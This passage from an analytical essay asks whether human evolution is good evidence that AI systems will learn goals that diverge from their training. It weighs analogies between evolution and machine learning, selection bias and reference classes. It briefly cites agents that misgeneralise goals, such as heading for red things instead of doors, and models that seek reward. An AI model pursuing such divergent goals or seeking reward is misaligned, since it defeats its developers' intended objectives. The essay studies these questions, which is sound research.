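|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments fully relevant | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Each experiment worth a twentieth | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

If the question is how systems like today's will behave, the first row is closer to the truth and peralice is right. Soares and Yudkowsky worry more about systems that could outwit their developers. Nobody has experimented on such systems, so results from present models are themselves evidence from a reference class, like casualty figures from one war used to forecast another.

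That helps the human case only if humans deserve a much higher weight than the experiments. Unlike small maze agents, humans are intelligent enough to change their circumstances drastically. But humans don't learn by gradient descent from human text, whereas today's language models do and their successors probably will. If someone counts an experiment as a twentieth of a case because future AI will be different, they would find it hard to justify counting humans as a whole case.

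Some people defend the comparison as a way to explain the problem to beginners, whatever its value as evidence. peralice objects that if the comparison doesn't hold, beginners will only think they understand AI. A friend who read the essay asked for a better analogy, and peralice had none. The essay compares explaining AI to explaining how rockets move in space to someone who has only seen things move through air. Nothing in that person's daily life is similar, so they have to learn the subject directly.

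A commenter thought it unfair to treat evolution as an argument. The commenter saw the real argument as the general one that Garfinkel accepted, with evolution as one of several pieces of evidence for it. This is a reasonable way to defend the conclusion, but it gives the human case the same modest role that peralice does.

### Does the comparison predict anything else?

We can also judge how much weight to give evolution by checking whether it has been a good guide to machine learning on questions that have since been answered. One critic asked whether it predicts anything apart from doom. They pointed out that it doesn't explain why one version of gradient descent works better than another, and that researchers who study what networks tend to learn don't seem to use it.

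A supporter replied with a list of parallels, including these:

| In evolution | In machine learning |
|---|---|
| A species can adapt so closely to one niche that it does badly elsewhere | A model can fit its training data so closely that it does badly on new data |
| Species lose structures that a new environment makes useless | Models lose old skills when they train on a new task |
| Bacteria that resist antibiotics lose out to ordinary ones where there are no antibiotics | Models trained to withstand deliberately misleading inputs usually do worse on ordinary ones |
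| Mutation rates work best within a broad middle range | So do step sizes in gradient descent |

The critic was unimpressed because the supporter had drawn up the list after the results were known. For instance, developers usually shrink the step size as training goes on, and the critic knew of nothing in evolution that would have suggested this. The supporter answered that complex organisms generally have lower mutation rates per letter of DNA, so a clever person could have guessed that step sizes should fall as a model grows more complex. That may be true, but nobody in the exchange could name anyone who had made that guess.

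They also discussed a testable prediction. A process that moves in small steps can get stuck where every small step makes things worse, and larger steps sometimes free it. The critic asked whether this meant step sizes should rise and fall in cycles, and believed that this works less well in practice. Someone else mentioned a proof that periodic step sizes are faster for a certain class of idealised problems, but the participants did not pursue the question further.

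The critic argued that the brain has been a better source of ideas for AI than evolution. It inspired the networks that first made computers good at recognising images, and the practice of having a learning program replay its past experiences. The critic knew of no comparable contribution from evolution, but researchers have since used evolution strategies to train language models. The supporter added that counting inventions undervalues evolution, because evolution may suggest general facts that nobody would publish as a discovery.

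Most of the listed parallels hold, but they concern how well a learner performs, while the dispute is about which goals it learns. They show that natural selection and gradient descent both improve something by small changes, which hardly anyone denies. A forecast about goals is a better test. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues described an agent that learns to head for red things instead of doors, and two years later Langosco and colleagues trained agents that made mistakes of this kind. The forecast succeeded, but only part of that success counts in favour of the comparison with evolution, because Hubinger and colleagues relied mainly on arguments about machine learning. The evidence that some models seek reward itself counts against the comparison, since people don't seek fitness.

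Barnett and colleagues made a similar demand for testable predictions, and a commenter objected that they accept only empirical evidence. An argument can be sound without predicting anything new. But Soares and Yudkowsky presented human evolution as an observed case, so it is fair to ask how well such cases have worked as a guide.

### Who chose the example?

An example gives less information if someone picked it for its result. Suppose a writer can look through ten equally relevant cases and report one in which goals diverged. The writer will nearly always find one unless divergence is rare. Under the uniform prior, that report should raise our estimate of f only from 0.50 to 0.54, compared with 0.67 if the case had been picked without regard to its result.

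The human case is memorable partly because the mismatch is so striking. Celibacy and contraception attract more attention than a bird that keeps rearing chicks in a changed forest. A writer who picks humans from among all animals to estimate how often evolved drives fail in new conditions is therefore picking a conspicuous failure.

But writers have another reason to choose humans. *Evolution*, a page on a wiki about AI risk, explains that people draw on human evolution because it is the only known example of fully general, human-level intelligence. That reason would apply whatever humans had turned out to want. If the pool contains only creatures with that level of intelligence, humans are the only candidate, and the discount for picking doesn't apply. It still applies to anyone who goes through human desires and reports only those that diverged from fitness.

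Another kind of selection, which Cannell acknowledges in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, makes the human record look too reassuring. Suppose that half of all intelligent species wiped themselves out early because of what they wanted. Every remaining species would see that it had survived, just as it would if none had died out. Our own survival so far is therefore almost no evidence of how often a mismatch between desires and fitness is fatal. This selection doesn't hide the milder mismatch in humans, because survivors can observe it in themselves.

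The wiki page also lists several uses of human evolution in debates about AI. People cite it to show that human-level AI is possible, that a small change in brains can produce a large jump in ability, and that learned goals diverge from what selection favoured. All of these arguments depend on the same species and the same few million years, so together they may seem to provide more evidence than they do.
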